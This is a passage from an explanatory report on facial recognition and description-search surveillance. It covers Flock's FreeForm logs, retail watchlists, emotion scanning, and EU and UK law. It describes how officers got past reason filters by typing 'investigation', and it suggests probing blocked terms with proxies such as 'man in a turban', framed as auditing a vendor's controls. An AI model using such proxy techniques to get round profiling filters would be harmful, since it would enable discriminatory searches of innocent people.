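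The Home Office also uses faces to supervise people it already knows. In 2022 it ordered smartwatch-like devices for foreign nationals with criminal convictions, who would have to photograph themselves several times a day. The device checks that the right person is wearing it and reports their location. Identifying a known person raises fewer questions about innocent passers-by, but the device is a heavy burden on the wearer.

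The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has promised legislation on police use of live facial recognition. If the law covers only the police, immigration officers could end up using the same technology under looser rules, so whom the law covers will matter as much as how it limits cameras.

### Who or what raised the suspicion

| Case | What raised suspicion | What the software did | What followed | Automated trait detection? |
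|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, cars | A person or camera noticed uncovered hair | Connected a number plate with an owner | Text messages, confiscated cars, court cases | No for reports through the app; unclear for cameras |
| Iran, university gate and drones | Uncovered hair | Reportedly recognised faces at the gate | Unclear | Possibly |
| Moscow | A protest, or a name on a police list | Matched faces | Arrests, fines, preventive stops | No |
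| Hungary | Attendance at a banned march | Could return five possible identities | Charges against organisers, none against ordinary marchers in Budapest | No |
| United States | An agent's choice of place or person | Matched faces with government records | Arrests, stored photographs | No |
| United Kingdom | A name on a watchlist | Matched faces | Police arrests; little evidence on immigration | No |

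A council that asks only whether software detects ethnicity or political opinion would approve nearly every system in this table. Russian police did not need software to infer that Glukhin opposed the government. Hungarian police could select people by choosing to film a Pride march and treating everyone there as an offender, including the many straight supporters, without having to guess anybody's sexual orientation.

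Before cameras could identify people, acting on such a choice was difficult. Police could film a crowd of 100,000, but officers could name only the people they recognized, so most people in a large crowd were fairly safe. Searching faces against a national register removes much of that protection. The size of the crowd still helped in Budapest, but the protection was political, because the government would have had to punish a very large number of its own voters.

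Remedies came late or not at all. Glukhin waited nearly four years for a judgment that Russia ignored. The organisers in Hungary waited until the following spring for a European ruling that ended their prosecutions, and a change of government also helped them. A woman in Iran whose car the police have impounded has no such court to turn to. Someone ICE scans and releases may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

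So in the invented city, declining the trait labels would not be enough to prevent an outcome like Hungary's. Suppose the council buys only the pedestrian count, and the supplier keeps the video for a month. If the national parliament then bans a march, police can ask for the street's footage from the afternoon of the march and compare the faces with the identity-card register. The council would have no say in the search, but it can decide beforehand whether a pedestrian counter needs to keep any video.

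## Police searches by description and trait detection by companies

Several companies sell American police software that searches camera footage for people by description, and public-records requests have revealed some of the search terms officers type. Much less is known about the systems that shops, railways and arenas run for their own purposes, which outsiders have usually learned about from lawsuits or leaked documents.

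### Searching without a face

BriefCam, whose menus of clothing and hair colours EFF described, also lets an officer pick a person in one clip and search other clips for people who look similar. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025 that users of Veritone Track, a similar tool, choose attributes such as body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, and that the software arranges the matching clips into a timeline of a person's movements. Track had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had been using it since August 2024.

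Flock Safety, an Atlanta company known for its number-plate readers, replaces the menu with a text box called FreeForm, where officers can type a description such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" (Flock Safety, *Flock FreeForm*). Officers can include cameras that other agencies, campuses and businesses have agreed to share, and can request an alert when a possible match appears. Some of the footage comes from Flock's Condor cameras, which turn and zoom to follow people. *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes reporters who watched one zoom in on a woman walking her dog near Atlanta.

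According to Thomas (2026), in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, a post on Flock's website, FreeForm finds only vehicles on the company's plate readers. This limit protects pedestrians, but it does little to keep drivers' politics private, because a campaign sticker on a car can reveal them.

All three products can fall outside a ban on facial recognition. San Francisco's 2019 ban, for example, covers software that helps identify or verify somebody from their face, and a search for a green coat does not use the face. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that Track was meant to help identify criminals where the rules prevent police from tracking faces.

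A description search can still lead police to a person's name. If officers follow someone in a green coat to a parked car, they can use the plate to find the registered owner. They may also get a clear image of the person's face, which any agency permitted to use facial recognition could run through that system. Vendors can fairly reply that police have always circulated descriptions, and that a coat is weaker evidence of identity than a face. But a description read over the radio reaches only the officers on duty that day, while a text search covers stored footage from every camera in the system.

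### What officers typed

404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, published in 2026, found that police had used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to look for people. One query was "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some queries included the person's race or signs of their political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once.

A witness might mention most of these details. Witnesses often mention race as well, so a query that includes it does not prove that the officer was profiling anyone. But the software must then decide who in the footage looks Black or Hispanic, and it may return innocent people along with the suspect.

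The count of "hundreds" of searches probably includes some demonstrations that were not police work. The reporters' examples include "person on skateboard" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that publishes audit logs from public-records requests, found searches with exactly this wording from October 2025, apparently by a Flock employee. The site is hostile to the company, but the wording is unusual enough that a coincidence is unlikely.

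Other logs record why officers searched. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 entries in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. A camera can show that a man stood outside a shop for twenty minutes, but calling it loitering means guessing that he had no good reason to be there.

EFF found that more than 80 agencies ran hundreds of plate searches between June 2024 and October 2025 using the word "roma" or an anti-Roma slur, in many cases without mentioning a suspected crime. The officers supplied the ethnic label, and Flock's software only looked for plates. The searches went through thousands of police departments' systems. Each department had a log, but none appears to have objected, either because nobody read the log or because nobody who read it minded.

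### Whether the searches came before the blocks

Flock now says its software prevents searches by race and religion. The searches in the logs may reflect a problem the company has since fixed if they came before that safeguard, but if they came later, the safeguard failed. Which of these applies differs between searches about politics and searches about race.

FreeForm went into early access in March 2025, according to van Pelt, in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation*, an article on the same campaign site. Some form of moderation followed within months at most. Logs from Louisville, Kentucky, that end in mid-July 2025 already have columns for the text of a query and for "moderation", as Have I Been Flocked's *Louisville, KY 2022* reports. Logs from Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, contain actual decisions from August to December 2025. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*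 lists them, and a selection shows how the filter behaved:

| Query | Filter's decision |
|---|---|
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Warn |
| "a car with a british flag" | Warn |
| "pink ribbon sticker on plate" | Warn |
| "vehicle with a Falcons logo" | Allow |
| "yellow backpack", searching for people | Allow |
| "car with two occupants" | Block |
| "crazy looking car" | Block |

Thomas explains that content touching on free speech, religion or assembly triggers a warning, and that if the user proceeds, the search goes to a superior for review. According to the campaign site, all of the political searches went through. The safeguard still worked as Flock had designed it, because it let users proceed after a warning. The protection depends on a superior having time to read the query and being willing to object.

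The 606 Dunwoody searches are good evidence about the filter but poor evidence about police, because an organisation called "Flock Intelligence" ran them. Testing by the company explains the searches better than long-term surveillance by a private party, which the campaign site suspects partly because the same queries about armoured trucks recur every month. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports that the company announced its natural-language search under the name Flock Intelligence in August 2025, the same month the searches began. Thomas says that employees test the moderation on live cameras in Dunwoody with the city's permission. However, the logs hide the operator's name and case number, so Dunwoody's police could not use them to confirm this.

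It is less clear when Flock began blocking searches by race. In April 2026, Thomas's list of queries that return nothing included slurs, sexual innuendo and personal names, but no ordinary words for race. *Surprise, Surprise* (Chemello, 2026) reports that by July Flock was denying that searches by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality were possible. In September, WIRED reconstructed part of the software from the code that officers' browsers receive. Its findings included blocks on terms for race, ethnicity and religion, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

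Without dates for the race searches that 404 Media found, nobody can say whether they came before those blocks or got past them. They seem more likely to have come before, given what the April list leaves out. If so, FreeForm accepted words for race for some time after it had a filter that rejected "crazy looking car".

Flock's account of its rules is also unclear. Thomas promises a warning for religious and political content, but then writes that searches such as "Star of David" or "Japanese flag" should not return results. In Dunwoody, the filter blocked "Star of David" but only warned about a British flag. The company may have tightened the rule in between or may treat the two symbols differently.

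### Waiting for a description

WIRED's reconstruction also revealed a watchlist that doesn't rely on faces. An officer marks part of a city and enters a description, such as "person wearing scrubs" (TechRadar's example), and the software monitors the cameras there until someone matches it.

Such an alert can be for the wrong person even when the software has identified the clothes correctly. Suppose 2% of the 100,000 people who pass the invented city's cameras each day are men in dark hoodies, and police are looking for one of them. A system that made no mistakes would flag 2,000 people a day, and at most one would be the suspect. If he instead wore an orange coat and used crutches, a watchlist for that description might flag only him. The council should therefore ask how many people an average description fits, as well as how accurately the software recognises hoodies.

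A newer Flock product, OS Investigate, can search without a description. An officer enters a place, a period and a pattern of behaviour, and the software returns people or vehicles that fit. WIRED found 14 prompts that need no plate, name or physical description, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. One flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, a pattern that fits most families' cars as well as many thieves' cars. The tool can also link a plate to names, relatives and phone numbers. Flock did not dispute these features but said it was still developing the product with a small group of police partners and might change it before a wider release. WIRED could not see what checks run on Flock's servers.

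### Flock's defence and the cities that left

According to Fortune (2026), Flock says that misuse is unacceptable and that it logs every search and reviews it with Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual activity for administrators. The company also warns that cities without its cameras will take longer to solve crimes. Its best illustration of FreeForm's value comes from an operator in Elk Grove, California, who said a search could produce three cars where he might once have gone through 6,000. This is a customer testimonial on a sales page, but the saving is believable, and it also means that officers look at fewer uninvolved drivers.

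On 13 August 2026 Flock announced further safeguards. It cut the default storage period to seven days, added automatic lockouts for unusual activity, and said that by the end of the year officers would have to attach a case code to every search. Shorter storage is the strongest of these, because nobody can search video that no longer exists. Requiring officers to give a reason is a weaker safeguard. The ACLU of South Dakota, a civil-liberties group, reports that officers got past an earlier filter on improper reasons by typing "investigation" or "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, but officers can still choose an acceptable reason that is untrue. The group adds that nobody has independently evaluated the audit tool.

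Many cities have left Flock anyway. In Bellingham, Massachusetts, police chief Kenneth Fitzgerald learned during a criminal investigation that his cameras offered FreeForm description search. He had told residents that the system was "a license plate reader only", according to The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026). WHDH (2026), a Boston television station, reports that his main concerns were pricing and transparency, and that Flock had tried to change the contract while it was in force.

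In most other places the dispute was about who else could search the cameras. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) describes one such case in Mountain View, California. Without the police knowing, a statewide search setting had been active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief switched off the cameras in February 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

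Cambridge, Massachusetts, cited a "material breach of our trust" in its announcement (City of Cambridge, 2025). Tempe and Cave Creek in Arizona dropped Flock within three hours of each other, and Cave Creek objected that the network gives outside police access. Dallas is dropping most of its Flock cameras, according to Axios' *Dallas "cancels" most Flock cameras amid blowback* (2026). Nearby Wylie is also dropping Flock but may reconsider if the company makes changes, while Fort Worth is keeping its cameras. In November, voters in League City, Texas, rejected the plate readers, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026).

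These departures are numerous but have not shrunk the company. TechSpot (2026) reports a count of 165 cancellations in nearly eight months of 2026. Flock replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one, but did not give the totals. A city that leaves may also buy the same function elsewhere. Motorola now sells police a natural-language search for vehicles, according to 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site.

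### Watchlists at a pharmacy and an arena

Private companies have used facial recognition to keep out people they distrust. Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain, ran it in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, staff put tens of thousands of people suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct on a watchlist. Many of the pictures were low-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones.

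When the software reported a match, employees received an alert and might follow the customer, search them or order them to leave. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In one five-day period, a single entry on the list produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. No shopper could have visited them all, so a simple check at head office would have caught the error. The software only compared faces. Staff had labelled people on the list as likely thieves, and a false match applied that label to someone else.

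Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the FTC announced a settlement in December 2023. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores. Because the system was no longer in use, the settlement protected customers mainly by discouraging other retailers.

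MSG Entertainment, which owns Madison Square Garden in New York, used accurate facial recognition matches for a purpose many people objected to. In 2022 it barred from its venues lawyers at about 90 firms that were suing it, including those with no part in the cases. Its staff could find the lawyers' photographs on the firms' websites. That November, the system identified a New Jersey lawyer who had come to the company's Radio City Music Hall with her daughter's Girl Scout troop, and guards turned her away.

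The relevant trait was her employer, which no camera had to infer. Better software would have helped the company catch more lawyers. A state judge ordered the company to admit lawyers who already held tickets to shows, but an appeals court lifted the order in March 2023. A federal judge later dismissed a separate claim under the city's biometric law. Neither case ended the ban.

### Advertising doors and station cameras

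In 2018 ViaQuatro, the private operator of a São Paulo metro line, fitted platform doors with advertising screens and cameras. When passengers looked at an advertisement, software estimated their age group, gender and emotional reaction from their faces. ViaQuatro could use the totals to show advertisers how people responded, and it argued that the system did not identify anyone.

The consumer group Idec sued that August, and within weeks a judge ordered the cameras turned off. In 2021 the court ruled against ViaQuatro and awarded 100,000 reais in collective damages, which an appeals court raised to 500,000 in 2023. The operator had collected the data without consent from people who had to use the platform to catch a train, so the case did not depend on whether the software could tell pleased passengers from bored ones.

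Britain's Network Rail also tried trait detection at its stations. Documents that Big Brother Watch obtained and WIRED reported on in June 2024 describe sending images from cameras near ticket barriers to Amazon's Rekognition software. The software estimated passengers' age range and gender and looked for emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger. According to the documents, this data could help measure passenger satisfaction and increase income from advertising and shops. The programme also tested less contentious uses, such as spotting people on the tracks.

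The head of Purple Transform, a contractor on the trials, told WIRED that the emotion and demographic analysis was stopped during the trials and that no images were stored while it was running. No court or regulator had ordered the analysis to stop. Passengers had little chance to object, since most learned about the trials only after a campaign group requested the documents. Even a reliable age estimate would have been a weak reason to photograph people at a barrier, and the emotion readings have the defects that Barrett and colleagues documented.

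### Personality scores from profile pictures

In the 2025 working paper *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and a colleague used software to score about 96,000 LinkedIn photographs of business-school graduates on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include conscientiousness and extraversion. The scores helped predict the rank of the graduates' schools, their pay and how they moved between jobs. These results don't prove that the software measures personality, though a recruiter could easily think they do.

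The link to personality itself comes from an earlier study by Kachur and colleagues, published in 2020. They trained software on photographs of about 12,000 volunteers who had filled in questionnaires. Given two randomly chosen people, the software correctly identified which one scored higher on a trait about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An employer who used it to choose the more conscientious of two applicants would pick the wrong one about 42% of the time.

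The LinkedIn scores may predict pay because managers prefer a certain kind of face. If so, people with that face will earn more whatever their personality, and software trained to find such faces will appear to predict success. Using it to hire people would repeat the managers' preference, much as a "criminal" classifier repeats the suspicions of the police. The way people took their pictures could also contribute, as with the dating photographs. The paper warns that screening applicants this way raises concerns about discrimination and personal autonomy. Its scores were not used to make decisions about the graduates.

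### Hiring, housing and shops

HireVue, an American company that records job interviews, made the best-known commercial attempt to score faces in hiring. It used facial movements as one factor in assessing applicants. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the feature. The company said that in its own research, visual analysis had added little to what it could predict from applicants' words. HireVue continued to assess what applicants said.

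Tenants have sometimes stopped a system before it started. The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn wanted facial recognition at the doors of about 700 apartments. More than 130 tenants filed objections with the state housing agency in 2019, and the landlord withdrew the plan that November. Unlike rail passengers, the tenants knew about the plan and could organise against it. A lock that recognises residents doesn't have to infer any traits, but it records when each tenant comes home and with whom.

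The 2026 disputes are easiest to find in shops, though they concern faces and prices more than hidden traits. Crow's Nest lists a class action alleging that the cosmetics brand MAC scanned customers' facial geometry without consent. It also reports that Maryland has banned surveillance pricing of groceries in stores of at least 15,000 square feet. A shop could use a guess at a shopper's age or gender, among other data, to set such prices.

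### Testing a vendor's filter and its logs

If the council in the invented city considers buying a description search, it can test the vendor's controls before signing. The council needs to know what blocking a term does before it decides whether blocked terms are enough as a policy.

**Blocked terms.** The vendor should list every prohibited category and the date each prohibition took effect, and state whether the system blocks a prohibited query or only warns the user. Verkada, for example, prohibits searches for race, ethnicity, nationality, religious belief and educational qualifications, as well as subjective descriptions such as "attractive" or "wealthy". The same rules should apply to alerts and watchlists, which keep running long after an officer enters the search terms.

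For each blocked term, a tester should try a misspelling, another language and several visible proxies. A search for "Sikh" may fail while "man in a turban" succeeds, and "Black man" may fail while "man with dreadlocks" succeeds. A small staged test is better than reading error messages. The council could ask 20 volunteers, five of them in turbans, to walk past a camera, and then try different search wordings. If any wording puts those five at the top of the results, the system can still pick out people in turbans even though the filter blocks the word "Sikh". The tester should also check that innocent queries still work.

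A useful query log records the exact text of each search, the filter's decision, the operator, the case number, the cameras searched and the results that the officer opened. It should include blocked searches too, because a supervisor should know if someone has tried ten times to search for "Muslim". Vendors differ in whether they log blocked searches, and so do features of the same product. The Dunwoody logs kept FreeForm's blocked queries, but Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) states that the company's filter for immigration and reproductive-care searches does not store or log prohibited queries.

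Logs should record searches made through other software in the same detail. Louisville's logs contain 590 searches from the data platform Peregrine, none with a user's name or search term. The council should also make sure that the vendor cannot change the log's format on its own. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* reports that Flock removed operators' names, plates and search filters from the logs it shares between agencies, and van Pelt found that the number of devices searched had also disappeared.

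Have I Been Flocked explains that only the searching officer's own agency could see the officer's full name in the audit log, while the agencies whose cameras were searched saw an abbreviation such as "J. Smi." The officer's colleagues were therefore the people best placed to identify a misbehaving officer. An auditor outside the police force should be able to see the complete log, including searches by outside agencies and by the vendor's employees.

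That auditor also needs to read enough of the log to find improper searches. If officers run 2,000 searches a month and 20 are improper, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 20, while a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance. Searching the whole log for words such as "roma" takes minutes and should come first, but it will miss an improper search if the officer typed "investigation" as the reason. The Berkeley board recommends checking the logs at least monthly, and blames the long delay in Mountain View on a lack of log reviews.

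**New features.** The Berkeley board found that the city's proposed contract let Flock make any upgrade it considered necessary without the city's consent, and capped the company's liability at a year's fees, about $65,000 to $80,000 per programme. The contract also did not let the city leave simply because it no longer wanted the service. The board asked that Flock be required to get written consent before activating any feature that affects access to data. Milford, Connecticut, goes further by requiring its elected board to approve expansions of surveillance, Crow's Nest reports.

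## Checking what the law forbids

The parts of the upgrade that the invented city could lawfully use depend on where it is. The European Union bans several kinds of trait detection. Britain has no law specifically on trait detection, but general privacy and equality rules apply, and the government has promised a bill. In the United States, the law varies by state and sometimes by city.

### The European ban on sorting people

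The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it on 8 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows new bans on AI-generated intimate images but no change to Article 5(1)(g), the ban most relevant here.

That article prohibits selling, putting into service or using a biometric categorisation system that categorises people individually, based on their biometric data, to work out their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban applies to both the vendor and the city. An assessor has to check each element of the ban separately, because it covers a system only if every element is met.

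The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This covers posture and movement as well as faces, but not clothes, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines the European Commission issued in February 2025.

British data-protection law, which the Home Office quotes in its consultation, defines biometric data more narrowly, requiring that the data also allow or confirm the person's unique identification. EU data-protection law has the same condition, but the AI Act's definition leaves it out. The difference matters for street cameras because software can guess ethnicity from a face with four pixels between the eyes, which may be too small to identify anybody. A vendor could still argue for the narrower definition by citing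 one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), under which the term should be interpreted in the light of data-protection law.

The ban covers only systems that categorise people "individually", not those that describe a group as a whole. A vendor might therefore claim to produce only statistics, as St Petersburg's officials did, but the claim is weak if the software labels each face first.

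The short list of traits leaves out age, sex, disability, health, nationality, income and personality. It also uses "race" where data-protection law uses "racial or ethnic origin", so a vendor could argue that the list doesn't cover ethnic origin.

The drafters may not have considered how the ban would apply to description search. According to Freshfields' summary, the guidelines describe a system that sorts people into predefined categories, but an officer who types "Muslim man" defines the category on the spot. The vendor could argue that it sold a general search box, but the Act defines a product's intended purpose partly by its sales material, so a brochure that advertised searches by religion would undermine that argument. The ban also covers use as well as sale, so the officer's search could be illegal even if the product is not. No court seems to have ruled on this.

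### A badly worded exception

The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read on its own, the second phrase could exempt the police entirely.

There are good reasons to reject that reading. The matching recital gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which is very different from labelling passers-by by religion. Freshfields reports that the Commission ties the exception to datasets, for tasks such as checking that a collection represents different groups, and applies it outside policing too. The Commission also regards the ban as a special rule that takes precedence over the general rule on sensitive police data, which would make little sense if the ban did not apply to the police. However, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice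 has the final say.

A second exception, in the definition of biometric categorisation, covers systems that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a web shop's tool for trying on glasses. A street camera would not qualify, nor would advertising screens on a metro platform, because trains can run without them.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A security service could therefore use software that labels people by ethnicity even where the police may not. If the two share a camera network, the exemption depends on whether the system is still used exclusively for national security. The ban also appears not to cover a European company that builds ethnicity software only for a police force outside the EU, because the Act's definitions concern the EU market and use in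 the EU.

### Four uses tested against the ban

A camera that labels passers-by "Uyghur" or "non-Uyghur" from their faces meets every element of the ban, as long as "race" includes ethnic groups. It probably does, because the UN convention against racial discrimination, which all EU countries have joined, counts discrimination based on ethnic origin as racial discrimination. Poor accuracy is no defence, because a system that is right 70% of the time still infers the trait.

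A search for "woman in a headscarf" falls outside the ban if the software relies on the clothing, even though the results may amount to a list of Muslim women. It is not always possible to tell what the software relies on, because an embedding of a whole pedestrian mixes the scarf with the face, build and skin colour. A model that has learned that certain faces often go with headscarves may rank those faces higher. To check for this, the council could adapt the test with volunteers in turbans by including women of the same ethnic background without headscarves and seeing whether they rank above other bareheaded women.

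The Act does not ban age estimates, because age is not on the list. They may count as "high-risk", the Act's term for systems that are legal but carry extra duties. High-risk systems include those that categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes". EU law protects people against age discrimination, which suggests that age qualifies, but a recital links the phrase to the sensitive data listed in data-protection law, which does not include age.

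Whether an emotion score is legal depends on where the camera is. Article 5(1)(f) bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. On a street, such software is high-risk but legal. But a street is also a workplace for bus drivers, cleaners and traffic wardens, and software that scores everybody will score them too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a supermarket may use such software to look for suspicious customers only if it does not track its staff. That condition would be hard to meet with 5,000 street cameras.

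Under another recital, detecting an obvious expression does not count as inferring an emotion, so software may report that a teacher is smiling but not that she is happy. The recital also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, so a fatigue alarm for lorry drivers is not emotion recognition.

### Crime predictions and live identification

Article 5(1)(d) bans software that predicts whether somebody will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A product that claims to find "criminal intent" in faces, using a method like Wu and Zhang's, fits this description. The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a vendor could add the time of day and the street's crime rate to the calculation and argue that the face was only one factor. The ban also doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime,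 such as when an officer follows up a witness's account of a green coat.

Article 5(1)(e) forbids building a face-recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage. A supplier therefore cannot keep the city's video for this purpose.

The rules on live face matching are the most detailed. Police may not use it in public places except for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
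- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Police must limit the search in time and place and may look only for specifically targeted people. A match alone cannot be the basis for a decision that harms a person legally.

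These limits are much tighter than current British practice. Police in an EU country could not lawfully have used the Southampton van to look for the suspect arrested for alleged fraud, because fraud is not on the list of serious crimes. Hungary's extension of face searches to petty offences would also be illegal if police ran the searches live.

The Act counts a search as live even after a short delay, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's working test, the delay is significant and the search is no longer live once the person has probably left the place. Searching footage of a march later that evening is therefore legal under this article, even if it identifies the same people as a live search would have.

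The ban on live matching does not restrict companies acting for themselves. It also does not cover watchlists of descriptions, because it concerns comparing people's biometric data with a reference database, and an alert for "person wearing scrubs" uses neither biometric data nor such a database.

### What applies now and what has to wait

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems that were already in use. National authorities have been able to penalise breaches since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Hikvision's 2020 revenue, the maximum would be about $700 million. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a vendor may risk a much larger fine than the city that buys from it.

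Since August 2026, operators of legal emotion-recognition and categorisation systems have had to inform the people exposed to them, except where the law permits the systems for fighting crime.

The high-risk duties were due to start on the same date, but the July amendment postponed them to December 2027. They would answer several of the council's questions, because vendors will have to test their systems against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, using data that represent the people and the place where the system will run. For the next year, a city that wants this testing has to require it in the contract. The wait may be longer for existing systems, since the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply. A vendor can normally avoid high-risk status by showing that its product does only a narrow procedural task, but not if the product profiles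 people.

One part of the amendment helps auditors. Testing whether software makes more mistakes about one ethnic group requires knowing the ethnicity of the people in the test, which is sensitive data. The 2024 Act allowed only vendors of high-risk systems to use such data for this. The new Article 4a, as Osborne Clarke shows, extends the permission to organisations that use the systems and to software that is not high-risk. Testers may use the data only if synthetic or anonymous data is inadequate. They must not give any other party access, and they must delete the data once the bias is corrected. A council could rely on this article for the local tests with volunteers, but not for keeping ethnicity labels on the public.

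### Data-protection law and guesses

The EU's general data-protection law, the GDPR, covers many cases that the AI Act does not. It prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Walking down a street does not count as explicit consent. A separate directive lets the police process such data only where strictly necessary, and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on these grounds.

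Two judgments of the Court of Justice make these rules apply to inferences. The first, in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations online, including their partners' names. The court held that data are sensitive if a person's sexual orientation can be deduced from them. By the same reasoning, a record of who wore a headscarf can be data about religion. In a case about Meta in July 2023, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, so it also protects someone whom the software wrongly labels as gay.

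Taken literally, this could make every street camera illegal, because they all film people wearing headscarves. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, said in its 2020 guidelines on video that footage of somebody in a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive, but becomes so when the operator processes it to deduce something about health. The board also concluded that a shop can estimate customers' age and gender to choose advertisements without this counting as sensitive processing, if the system neither identifies anybody nor infers other protected traits. The shop still needs a legal basis and has to tell its customers about the system.

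The operator's purpose determines whether the processing is sensitive. Filming a crowd is ordinary processing, but it becomes sensitive when the operator searches that footage for "headscarf" to find Muslims. A regulator can prove that such a search happened only if the query was logged and someone reads the log.

### Enforcement so far

Almost two years after the AI Act's prohibitions began, no fine under the Act for biometric categorisation appears to be public. Data-protection regulators have been more active, but mostly against companies identifying people rather than categorising them. In 2021 the Spanish regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for checking everyone who entered some of its shops against pictures of people courts had barred. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. The American company had collected billions of images of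 faces from the internet.

The closest case to trait detection involved voices. In 2022 the Hungarian regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €670,000, for using software that assessed customers' emotions from recorded calls. The bank had not properly told customers about it. The case shows that regulators could act on emotion scores before the AI Act, but one fine in one country is little evidence that vendors elsewhere should expect an inspection.

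### What the Strasbourg court held in *Glukhin*

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is separate from the EU, and its judgments matter in Britain too. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the case of the man with the cardboard figure, the court considered how the police had identified him and whether Russian law limited such searches.

The court called facial recognition highly intrusive and required a high level of justification for any use, with the highest for live use. A country therefore needs detailed rules on when police may use the technology, with strong safeguards against abuse. The court had strong doubts that Russian law met this standard, but it did not need to decide. It found that identifying Glukhin in this way was not "necessary in a democratic society", because his offence was minor and he had endangered nobody.

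The court also treated information about his part in a peaceful protest as data revealing political opinions. This helps in challenging police forces that build political lists without software designed to detect political views, because a force that films a march and names the marchers is processing sensitive data. But the judgment does not ban facial recognition, and a government could try to satisfy it by writing better rules and using the technology for more serious offences.

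### Britain: the *Bridges* judgment

In the leading British case, Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had scanned his face from a van on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and again at a protest the following March. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully, for three reasons.

The first was that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to send the van. The second was that the force's assessment of the effects on privacy was deficient as a result. The third was that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, although British public bodies have a duty to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The court could find a breach of this duty without proof that the software was biased. The manufacturer would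 not disclose the training data, which it regarded as a trade secret. The court understood the commercial motive but held that it did not excuse the police, because they cannot delegate the duty.

Under this third point, a British council that uses trait detection cannot answer an equality claim by saying that its vendor refused to provide error rates for different groups.

Bridges lost on another point that vendors may quote. The court accepted that the benefits of the scans outweighed their effect on him, which was slight because the system deleted his data almost at once. It also rejected the argument that the effect was greater because thousands of other people had passed the cameras. That reasoning fits a system that deletes the data of everyone it does not match, but it fits trait labels much less well, because a stored record of someone's apparent ethnicity or mood has a greater effect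 on each person, however many people are scanned.

British law has only general rules on detecting clothing and emotion. The Equality Act prohibits direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination, so stopping people with covered heads could be unlawful even though no law mentions searching for headscarves. In 2022 the ICO warned organisations about emotion analysis, which it considered immature and potentially discriminatory, but did not ban it.

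### The consultation and the promised watchdog

When the Home Office opened its consultation on 4 December 2025, it conceded that the existing rules are hard to understand. Residents of Croydon would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local police force's policies and assessments to understand why a camera may scan them on their high street. In a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament, the government listed a code of practice on surveillance cameras and guidance from the College of Policing among the rules that forces must follow in the meantime.

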